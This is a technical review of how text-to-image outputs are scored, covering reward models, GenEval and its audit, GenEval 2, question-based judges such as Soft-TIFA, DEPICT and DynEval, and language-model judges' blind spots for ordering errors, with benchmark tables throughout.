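*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) gave judges one image and two captions from Winoground, a benchmark of paired captions that use the same words in different orders. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng et al., 2026) gave judges one prompt and two images, one of which broke some of the requested spatial relations. The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct option, where guessing gives 50%.

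| Judge | Captions, Su and colleagues (%) | Images, Tang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 / HPSv2.1 | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 50.9 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 47.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 95.1 |

On the captions, the first three judges did barely better than chance. On the images, PickScore was close to chance and the other two were slightly below it. A generator trained on their scores would get almost no signal about which object should be on the left.

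HPSv3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to predict human preferences, did much worse than the original model on the captions. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style and quality as well as correctness, so a model can often use looks alone to predict which one people prefer. But HPSv3 did slightly better than the original on Tang and colleagues' images, so preference training does not seem to weaken every kind of spatial judgement.

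Selecting images with these scores helps little. In *Getting Space Right* (2026), images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met 70.8% of the requirements in a test of spatial understanding. When images were selected by PickScore, ImageReward or CLIP, the share was between 70.8% and 71.0%. Accuracy on position fell from 66.6% to between 65.1% and 65.7%.

However, training on a preference score does not necessarily make composition worse. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) introduces a training method and tests it on GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.4% after training on HPSv2.1 and to 69.0% after training on PickScore. Hong and colleagues saw detector scores fall under HPS, but they used a different training method, and their HPS run was unstable and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

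The most direct evidence of growing relational errors comes from a generator whose reward did check positions. Tang and colleagues tested a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on the GenEval reward, which uses short, simple prompts. On another benchmark, its score for basic relations rose from 0.769 to 0.851 on short prompts but fell from 0.758 to 0.577 on long ones. On a second set of long prompts, its score for two-dimensional layout fell from 0.819 to 0.445. These scores cover only relations, so the generator may have become worse at following long prompts in general. A developer who tested it only on short prompts like those in training would still have seen an improvement.

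Human labels confirm that the improvement on short prompts can be real. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also trained on the GenEval reward, on new prompts in the same style. For prompts that specified a position, people found at least one correct image in a set of eight from the original generator 52% of the time. After training, a single image was correct 92% of the time.

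## GenEval: checking images with object detectors and coordinates

The GenEval pipeline, which supplied some of the training rewards described above, is also a widely used benchmark for image generators, introduced in *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its verdicts matched human judgments well at first, but it later rejected so many correct images that its scores understated how much generators had improved.

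### How the pipeline works

GenEval has 553 prompts, which a program generated by filling templates with random colours, numbers, positions and objects. The objects come from the 80 classes in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

| Category | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One object | a photo of a backpack | 80 |
| Two objects | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork | 99 |
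| Counting | a photo of three apples | 80 |
| Colour | a photo of a blue carrot | 94 |
| Position | a photo of a cake below a baseball bat | 100 |
| Colour binding | a photo of an orange donut and a yellow stop sign | 100 |

Each prompt comes with a machine-readable list of its requirements, so no model has to interpret the wording. The pipeline checks an image in up to four steps:

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, looks for objects. For each one it returns a class name, a box, an outline and a confidence score. GenEval normally ignores detections with a confidence below 0.3.
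2. For counting prompts, the program compares the number of detections with the number requested. It raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to draw extra boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind.
3. For colour prompts, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the best match from ten colours.
4. For position prompts, the program compares the centres of the two boxes.

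If an image misses any requirement, it fails and the program gives a reason, such as a missing object.

The third step avoids CLIP's weakness at binding, because the detector has already identified the object and CLIP only has to classify its colour. When CLIP classified colours from the whole image, its agreement with people on the binding prompts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.01, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cropping and masking raised kappa to 0.49.

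Outside the counting category, GenEval sets no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image of three books and two laptops satisfies the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

### A suitcase under a table

GenEval measures vertical position from the top of the image, so larger values are lower down. Object A counts as below object B if

*y*_A > *y*_B + 0.1 · (*h*_A + *h*_B),

where *y* is the centre of a box and *h* its height. The rules for the other three directions work the same way. The margin prevents the program from finding a direction when two objects merge or nearly coincide, and Ghosh and colleagues chose the factor 0.1 because it matched human judgements best.

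Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that this kind of rule would probably reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box runs from 200 pixels at the tabletop to 600 at the floor, with its centre at 400. An upright suitcase between the legs runs from 280 to 580, with its centre at 430. To count as below the table, the suitcase's centre would have to be lower in the image than 400 + 0.1 · (300 + 400) = 470, so the image fails.

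If the suitcase lies flat and runs from 480 to 580, its centre is at 530 and the threshold falls to 450, so the image passes. The relation is the same in both images, but the table's box includes the empty space between its legs, and a tall suitcase fills most of it. Comparing the suitcase with the tabletop alone would give the right answer both times, but the rule uses only the box around the whole table.

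Coordinates also cannot be used to determine whether "left" in a prompt means the viewer's left or the left of someone in the image. The left hand of a person facing the viewer appears on the right of the image, as Gu, Li and colleagues note in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026).

### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with human judgements of 1,200 images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL generated 400 each, and the rest were web images that CLIP retrieved for the prompts. Five people judged each image. GenEval agreed with them 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

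After the researchers tuned a separate pass mark for each category, a plain CLIP score did almost as well overall, with 80% agreement on all images and 87% on the unanimous ones. As with FineGRAIN, some of these percentages are easy to reach, because GenEval passed only 3% to 13% of the position images from the three sources.

GenEval was stricter than human judges, scoring Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 50% and IF-XL at 61%, while people scored them at 57% and 72%. The comparison is rough because people judged images for a sample of 100 prompts.

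Ghosh and colleagues named the detector as the main limitation. It merged overlapping objects of the same kind and had trouble with clip art, and its outlines sometimes included the holes in an object, which caused errors in the colour check. They designed the pipeline so that users could replace each part as better models appeared, but their official code still installs the original detector, Mask2Former. Keeping it makes new scores comparable with old ones but also preserves its errors.

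### The 2025 audit

By December 2025, reports on many major generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image, had used GenEval as a main test. Kamath and colleagues checked whether its verdicts were still valid. They collected one image for each of the 553 prompts from each of eight generators, plus a second set from six of them using longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people judged each image, producing 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about accuracy and quality, so a badly drawn image could still count as matching its prompt.

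The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people accepted with the original prompts. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, calculated before rounding.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
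| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing mismatch benchmark drift. Because of this drift, GenEval ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people rated Gemini highest.

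GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images, but people rejected only 6.9%. At least 72% of GenEval's rejections were therefore false, and it rejected at least 19% of the correct images. These are minimums because they assume that GenEval rejected every wrong image.

Generators had nearly solved the benchmark, but GenEval's false rejections made it look as though they still had plenty of room to improve. With the more detailed prompts, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, while GenEval accepted 79.6% to 87.2%. New papers typically reported gains of 2 or 3 points over earlier models, much less than the error in GenEval's scores.

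The gap could have grown even if the detector had worked equally well on old and new images. A judge that always rejects 20% of correct images and accepts 19% of wrong ones would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.9% and Gemini 75.8%, almost the same as GenEval did. With a weak generator, the two kinds of error cancel out, but a strong one produces few wrong images for the judge to accept by mistake. However, the same judge would give Qwen-Image only 75.4%, 6 points below its actual score. The totals alone cannot show how much worse the detector became on newer images, so individual failures are better evidence.

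### Why exact rules did not help

For the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew a toothbrush in the air above a bus. The detector found the bus but labelled the toothbrush a bird, with a confidence of 0.43, so GenEval reported that the toothbrush was missing. The coordinate rule would have accepted the image if the detector had produced a box labelled as a toothbrush.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that the detector relied on the usual surroundings of objects in COCO, where toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands, and birds in the sky. Similarly, it labelled a dining table generated by Bagel as a bench; COCO's dining tables are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that the pipeline also often rejected correct images of a green hotdog, since hotdogs are rarely green.

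Under these rules, detector errors are more likely to reject a correct image than to pass a wrong one. An image passes only if the detector finds every required object, so a single miss is enough to reject it. If the detector recognises each object 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find both objects in only 81% of correct two-object images. Even a perfect position rule could not accept the rest. A wrong image usually passes only if the detector makes an error that happens to fit the prompt.

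A later audit found the same pattern. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, had GPT-5.5 judge 227 images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (83.7%), including 32 of the 36 position images and all 16 with two objects. GenEval's reasons for rejection included "Baseball bat not found" and a count of two apples instead of three. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, and the audit did not include images that GenEval had accepted.

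Newer generators do not always produce false rejections on this scale. Mun and colleagues also had a VLM pick the best of 32 images for each prompt, and GenEval accepted 96.4% of its choices. But when GenEval is used as a training reward, its false rejections leave correct images unrewarded if they don't look like COCO photographs, which could train a generator to avoid producing such images.

### SANEval and open vocabularies

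*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed list of 80 objects with a detector that can search for any word. A language model extracts the objects, attributes, relations and numbers from the prompt. It then adds synonyms and broader terms, so that for "albatross" the detector also searches for "seabird" and "large bird". Another call to the language model matches the detected objects to those in the prompt.

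To check a colour, SANEval crops the image to the object and asks a VLM an open question that does not reveal the expected answer, such as "What color is the dress?" A language model then scores how close the VLM's answer is to the requested colour. SANEval still judges relations such as left and right from the centres of the bounding boxes, and it cannot judge "behind" or "in front of".

Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 detections by hand to see where errors came from. They counted an error as a perception error if the detector drew a wrong box, and as a verification error if a language model or VLM mislabelled the object or misread its attribute.

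| Source of error | Detections | Share of all detections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 501 | 2.09 |
| Verification only | 253 | 1.05 |
| Both | 66 | 0.27 |

The remaining 96.58% were correct. But the audit covered only objects that the detector had found, and overlooked objects were a main cause of GenEval's false rejections.

SANEval's scores also agreed only weakly with human ratings. Four annotators rated 500 images from 1 to 5. The correlation with SANEval's scores was 0.222 when the average ratings were rounded and 0.104 when they were not. GenEval's correlation on the same images was −0.030. All the objects were in GenEval's vocabulary, so a wider vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

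SANEval does not check whether the language model read the prompt correctly or matched names correctly. Removing the synonyms and matching lowered scores by 43% to 76%, so the scores depend heavily on them, but this does not show that the higher scores are right. If the model accepts any "bird" as an albatross, an image of a seagull can pass. The counting check also reduces "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs" to six chairs, so an image of two green chairs and four red ones would get full marks for number.

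### Newer detectors with fixed rules

GenEval's approach can work well with newer models. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) adapted GenEval's position rules for prompts with negations, such as "a non-red cup", and combined them with a newer detector, a newer colour classifier and a model that estimates depth. On 600 images, the pipeline's kappa with the majority human verdict was 0.72. Of eight VLM judges, only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, with 0.74, and it needed about ten times as much memory.

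The pipeline rejected 15% of the images that people accepted, the lowest rate of any judge in the comparison. About 21% of the images it accepted were wrong. The researchers tuned some of the pipeline's thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. The pipeline also covers only 79 COCO classes.

The pipeline's verdicts do not depend on how a question is worded, unlike those of the VLM judges. When the researchers asked the judges whether a bench was "non-wooden" instead of "wooden", every judge's kappa fell, by up to 0.19.

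Even with a modern detector, a checker's accuracy depends on its thresholds. Mun and colleagues built a checker around SAM 3, a recent model that finds objects from text descriptions, and treated any uncertain requirement as unmet. Like GenEval, the checker erred towards rejection. Measured against verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.3% of the spatial relations it approved were correct, but it approved only 57.9% of the correct ones.

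### Programs that run on a scene graph

Programmatic VLM Evaluation applies exact checks to a different task, grading written answers to questions about photographs. In *Trust but Verify* (ICCV 2025), Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues started with photographs that people had captioned in detail. A language model had turned each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

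GPT-4o used the graph to write questions and answers, plus a short Python program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed to run (18.3% of cases) or returned a different answer (9.8%). They then removed about half of the rest for other faults, such as ambiguity, which left about 10,600 questions. People who checked a sample of 170 judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

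These programs check the benchmark's questions, not models' answers. To grade an answer, a language model splits it into claims. The helpfulness score measures how much of the reference answer these claims cover, based on the similarity of their embeddings. The truthfulness score is the share of claims that match the scene graph or that Grounding DINO confirms in the photograph.

The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, compared with at most 0.58 and 0.32 for three language-model judges. The method still relies on the caption, the models that extract the claims, and the detector. On average, it overestimated truthfulness by 11%, mainly because of the detector. Without the detector, it underestimated truthfulness by 15%, because even a long caption leaves out true details.

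Comparing embedding vectors also obscures differences that an exact check would catch. Asked how many stripes were on a wall, GPT-4o answered four instead of five and scored 78.4 out of 100 for helpfulness. On another question about the same photograph, it correctly described the day as sunny and scored 82.5.

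## GenEval 2: asking one question per element of the prompt

After their audit of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, a successor that replaces the object detector with a VLM. The VLM answers a short question about each element of the prompt, and a formula combines the answers into a score. These scores agree well with human judgments on GenEval 2's simple prompts. When a prompt depends on word order or negation, some ways of splitting it lose the structure that the judge should check.

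### Prompts of three to ten atoms

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, which a program generated from templates. It measures a prompt's length in atoms, where an atom is one object, attribute, count or relation. There are 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. One of the longest prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

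The prompts draw on 40 objects, half of them from COCO, and 18 colours, patterns and materials. Counts run from two to seven. The prompts also use six spatial relations, including "in front of" and "behind", which the first GenEval did not cover. The three actions are chasing, playing with and jumping over. The program combines these almost at random, so familiarity with typical scenes helps little.

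People judged the images that the eight generators in the audit produced for half of the prompts. They assessed each atom separately, and an image counted as correct only if every atom was right. Only one person judged each image, because three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of a pilot sample.

### Most atoms right, most images wrong

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the atoms right but only 31.0% of the prompts. Most of this gap arises because a prompt counts as right only if all its atoms are right. If each atom had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, an image with *n* atoms would be fully correct with probability 0.844^*n*, which averages about 36% over the eight prompt lengths.

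| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if atoms are independent (%) | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini's images, judged by people (%) | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The estimate fits well up to six atoms, but Gemini did worse than expected on all the longer prompts, probably because each atom goes wrong more often in a crowded scene. The kinds of atom involved do not explain the shortfall. Gemini drew 99.0% of objects and 91.4% of attributes correctly, but only about 70% of counts and spatial relations. Even with a separate rate for each kind, multiplying the rates for the ten atoms of the flamingo prompt gives 22%, far above the 4% of images that people accepted at that length.

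Qwen-Image had the best result for whole prompts, 35.8%, after GPT-4o had expanded the prompts into detailed descriptions. Current generators would probably do much better. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched their prompts from 1 to 10, scoring Qwen-Image at 3.04 and the newer GPT Image 2 at 8.96.

### From answers to a score

Kamath and colleagues compared three ways of scoring an image with a VLM. VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, asks one question about the whole prompt:

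VQAScore = *P*("yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'?").

TIFA, a method from 2023, has a language model write several questions with expected answers. The score is the share that the VLM answers as expected:

TIFA = (number of expected answers given) / *N*.

Soft-TIFA, the method designed for GenEval 2, asks one question per atom and uses the probability *p*ᵢ that the VLM assigns to each expected answer. It combines these probabilities with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean:

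Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N) / *N*

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = (*p*₁ · … · *p*_N)^(1/*N*).

Templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so every atom is checked. When a language model writes the questions, it can miss some atoms.

Suppose the prompt is "three red cubes and a sphere" and the image shows only two cubes. The VLM assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the expected answers about the cubes, their colour and the sphere, but only 0.10 to "three".

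| Score | With two cubes | If the count were right (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.81 |

If the four probabilities are reliable and independent, their product is the chance that the whole image is correct. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct, so if it were used as a training reward, an image with one serious error would still receive most of the reward. The geometric mean penalises that error more, and Kamath and colleagues use it to score whole prompts.

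However, the geometric mean becomes more lenient as prompts get longer, because it takes the *N*th root of the product. In an example from the paper, the VLM assigned a probability of 0.00000008 to the requested count, which the image did not match. If every other answer had a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.004 for a prompt with three atoms but 0.19 for one with ten.

A developer could instead accept an image only if the VLM confirms every atom. Suppose the VLM answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. For a ten-atom prompt, the developer would accept only 3% of images with one wrong atom, but would also reject 40% of correct images. For a three-atom prompt, the developer would reject 14% of correct images.

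### Agreement with people

Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results with four VLMs, using the geometric mean for Soft-TIFA.

| VLM | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
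| Qwen3-VL | 92.4 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 86.6 | 90.6 |

Soft-TIFA did best with all three Qwen models, but its lead over VQAScore shrank from 6.0 points with the oldest to 2.1 with the newest. With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead. Splitting the prompt may matter less when the VLM is better at handling a whole prompt.

Every score in the table depends partly on the mix of easy and hard prompts. The human verdicts imply that a judge could reach an AUROC of about 75 on Gemini's images without looking at them, by giving shorter prompts higher scores. A judge that supplies training rewards has to compare images for the same prompt, where prompt length doesn't help, so the figures may overstate how well these methods would rank them.

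VQAScore also agreed less with people on images from generators released after the VLM it used, while Soft-TIFA's agreement fell by less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a change in how images look affects answers about single atoms less than answers about the whole prompt, though they expect that a larger change could cause the same problem for Soft-TIFA. Another reason may be that wrong images from newer generators tend to contain fewer errors, and a VLM asked one question about the whole prompt may easily miss a single error.

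Soft-TIFA is still too generous to whole images, as the percentages below show.

| Generator | People | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0 | 44.6 |

A high AUROC does not rule this out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The first GenEval had the opposite problem and scored Gemini too low.

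Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the arithmetic mean, even though it looks more accurate, with 82.8% for Gemini against a human score of 84.4%. For actions such as chasing, the VLM gave four recent generators an average score of 31.4, while people accepted 65.0%. A generator trained on these scores would often go unrewarded for drawing an action correctly.

Some researchers add a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from both Qwen3-VL and a larger VLM, InternVL3.5-38B, answering the same questions. Comparing the scores can reveal whether a gain depends on one VLM's mistakes, but both judges still miss anything the questions leave out. The paper therefore uses four extra questions to check for visual styles that the prompt did not request. For two of the training methods it tested, 52.3%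 to 99.9% of the test images had an unrequested lighting or film style.

### Questions that depend on one another

A VLM can answer that an image contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, address such contradictions by recording which questions depend on others. A language model builds the graph in three steps:

1. It splits the prompt into small units of meaning. "A blue motorcycle" gives one unit for the motorcycle and another for its being blue. A relation such as "the motorcycle is next to a door" is a unit that names the relation, its subject and its object.
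2. It turns each unit into a yes-or-no question.
3. It links each question to those that must have a positive answer first. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?"

If the answer to the first question is "no", every question that depends on it also counts as "no". Without this rule, an image can earn credit for the colour or position of an object it does not contain. In one example, the VLM found no bicycle but still confirmed that a stop sign was below the bicycle.

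Cho and colleagues tested the rule on images from three generators. With PaLI, the best VLM in their comparison, the rule raised the share of answers that matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. It hardly changed the correlation with people's overall ratings of the images, which was 0.570 without the rule and 0.571 with it. The rule mainly helps identify what is wrong with an image more reliably. It also increases the penalty when the VLM overlooks an object, because one false "no" removes the credit for that object's attributes and relations.

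The graph also reduces repetition. Experts judged 97.5% of its questions to be distinct, compared with 65.4% for TIFA, which might generate both "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" Including both gives the motorcycle extra weight in the average. Soft-TIFA has one question per atom, which avoids this repetition, but its formula has no rule for dependencies.

### How a relation gets lost

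Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog chasing a white dog", and a language model splits it into these questions:

- Is there a brown dog?
- Is there a white dog?
- Is one dog chasing another?

An image of the white dog chasing the brown one passes all three questions. The question "Is the brown dog chasing the white dog?" would reveal the error, but it combines the two colours with the relation, so it tests more than one atom.

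Lin and colleagues found this problem in practice. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", the Davidsonian method generated the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" Both answers can be "yes" even if the two people's moods are swapped in the image. GenEval 2 largely avoids the problem because the objects in each prompt are of different kinds, so a question like "Are the bicycles in front of the cows?" identifies both objects without further description.

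*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on Winoground's paired captions. When a language model first split each caption into units of meaning, 13% of the pairs had identical questions for both captions, so the questions could not distinguish them. The group score was 44.8% with this method, compared with 65.8% when the model wrote questions directly from the full caption.

### One question or many?

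Lin and colleagues argue for asking a single question because it keeps the prompt intact. They compared the methods on Winoground using the same VLMs for each. The table shows group scores, on which random guessing would score 16.7%.

| VLM | TIFA | Davidsonian questions | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15.5 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 |

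However, the methods in this comparison differ in two ways. VQAScore asks one question and uses the probability of the answer, while the other two methods ask several questions and count only the final answers. LLaVA answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose correct answer was "no". Counting answers discards the model's uncertainty and often produces ties, which Winoground counts as failures.

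Ramos and colleagues separated the two effects with a newer VLM, Qwen3.5-27B. With a fixed set of questions, replacing final answers with probabilities raised the group score from 48.5% to 64.8%. VQAScore, which asks a single question, reached 75.5%. Much of the older methods' weakness therefore came from how they scored the answers, but asking a single question still scored more than ten points higher on word order.

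The case for asking many questions is stronger when a prompt contains many separate requirements. Part of the evidence comes from GenEval 2, where Soft-TIFA had the higher AUROC with the Qwen models. Separate answers also let a developer see whether the count or the colour was wrong, which a single score doesn't show. Asking many questions is slower, taking 0.36 seconds per image compared with 0.10 for VQAScore in one of Ramos and colleagues' tests. Most of the extra time goes into writing the questions, so scoring more images for the same prompt takes less time per image.

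Which approach agrees better with human ratings depends on the benchmark. With the same VLM, Soft-TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.762 on TIFA160, against 0.737 for VQAScore. On GenAI-Bench, which has more complex prompts, Soft-TIFA's correlation was 0.546, against 0.698 for VQAScore. Negation was a major reason for the gap on GenAI-Bench, where Soft-TIFA's correlation fell to 0.062 on prompts with a negation.

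### DEPICT and the expected answer "no"

Ramos and colleagues trace this failure to the assumption that the right answer to every question is "yes". Given the prompt "a park with no dogs", a language model may generate the question "Is there a dog?" A judge that rewards "yes" then scores an image with a dog higher than one without, as embedding scorers tend to do.

Their method, DEPICT, has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

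agreement = *P*(yes | image) · *P*(yes | caption) + *P*(no | image) · *P*(no | caption).

Suppose the VLM reads the caption about the park and gives a probability of 0.97 to "no" and 0.03 to "yes".

| Image | Probability of "yes" from the image | Score if "yes" is always right | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| A dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

DEPICT gives less weight to questions whose answers are unclear from the caption. It then takes an equally weighted average of the result and VQAScore, so the final score also reflects the prompt as a whole. The table shows DEPICT's results with Qwen3.5-27B, and the NegBench figures are for that benchmark's multiple-choice task.

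| Method | Winoground group score (%) | NegBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Davidsonian questions | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 64.8 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| Agreement score alone | 65.8 | 88.3 |
| DEPICT | 74.5 | 86.9 |

The agreement score fixed the problem with negation but hardly helped with word order. DEPICT's Winoground score comes mainly from its VQAScore half and is one point below VQAScore alone, which is within the margin of error. When Ramos and colleagues let the VLM reason before answering, DEPICT reached 80.0% and VQAScore 78.2%, but reasoning reduced DEPICT's accuracy on NegBench and its agreement with human ratings.

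The Soft-TIFA figure on NegBench does not fairly measure the method in GenEval 2. Ramos and colleagues applied Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean to their own questions, which they had instructed the language model to phrase positively. GenEval 2 has no negated prompts, and its templates include an expected answer for every question. A template for negation could list "no" as the expected answer to "Is there a dog?" The error comes from assuming that the answer should always be "yes", which a judge can avoid while still splitting the prompt into questions.

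DEPICT correlated more strongly with human ratings than VQAScore or Soft-TIFA did on all three benchmarks that Ramos and colleagues used, but the gain was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.698 to 0.720. The gain there was about three times as large on prompts with counting, comparison, negation or similar requirements as on simpler prompts.

The two answers can agree and both be wrong. The same VLM processes the caption and the image, so a bias that affects both can produce the same mistake twice. The VLM can also misread the image. In one failure, DEPICT correctly inferred from the caption that there should be no bottle, but the VLM detected one that was not there. VQAScore made the same mistake, and the correct caption ranked third out of four.

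### DynEval: training a model to write the questions

A developer can also train one small model to write the questions and answer them. For *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained versions with two and four billion parameters on 250,000 examples from a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, without using human ratings. DynEval first writes questions about the prompt and scores the image from 1 to 5 on each. It then lists the objects and relations in the image, writes a second set of questions about distortions and other visual faults, and scores the image on those. The final score gives equal weight to the average from each set.

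The larger version of DynEval correlated better with human ratings than Soft-TIFA did on four of the six benchmarks where Marjit and colleagues report both. On GenAI-Bench, DynEval scored 0.595, VQAScore 0.553 and Soft-TIFA 0.482. But VQAScore was using an older VLM. When Ramos and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-VL-4B, the model from which DynEval was developed, VQAScore reached 0.628, above DynEval's 0.595. On TIFA160, DynEval still scored much higher, at 0.802 compared with 0.658. The benefit of DynEval's special training therefore depends on the benchmark, and some of its apparent advantage came from its newer base model.

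Combining the two averages can also hide a structural error. Suppose an attractive image has two colours swapped. It scores 1 on two of the ten questions about the prompt and 5 on the other eight, so it averages 4.2. If it scores 5 on every question about visual quality, its final score is 4.6 out of 5. A developer who uses DynEval to check composition would do better to look at the prompt scores separately.

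## True statements arranged into a false account

A judge that checks a text one fact at a time can miss how the facts relate, just as an image judge can miss relations when it splits up a prompt. A news report can consist entirely of true statements and still mislead readers about who did what, in what order or why. Language-model judges have also missed ordering errors when they read the whole text.

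### What text judges miss

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five language-model judges could detect planted errors, using the same three ways of asking as FOCUS. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and then rewrote them with specified errors. Graduate students checked the altered answers and counted an error as valid only if it should lower the answer's score. The final set has 1,884 answers with 22 kinds of error and 516 with harmless changes.

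GPT-4-Turbo was also the best judge when no reference answer was available. The table shows the percentage it missed for six of the 22 kinds of error.

| Planted error | Single score | Pairwise, with axes and rules | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 27 | 4 |
| Fact replaced by its negation | 46 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong name | 51 | 28 | 9 |
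| Wrong chronological or logical order | 75 | 97 | 66 |
| Requested sequence ignored | 59 | 98 | 80 |

A reference answer helped most with negation. The judge overlooked nearly half of the negated facts when it graded an answer alone, but gave none of them full marks when it had the reference. It still missed most errors of order, probably because a reordered answer contains everything the reference does, while a negated fact contradicts a sentence in it.

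With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 66% of the answers with errors of chronological or logical order and to 63% of those with harmless changes, so it treated the two about equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave full marks to only 21% of the answers with order errors, but also to only 33% of those with harmless changes, so part of its apparent advantage came from stricter grading.

The judge's written explanations add little. In single scoring, GPT-4-Turbo missed 53 of the 71 errors of chronological or logical order, and its explanations mentioned only three of those 53. The judge therefore rarely identified an error and then failed to lower the score.

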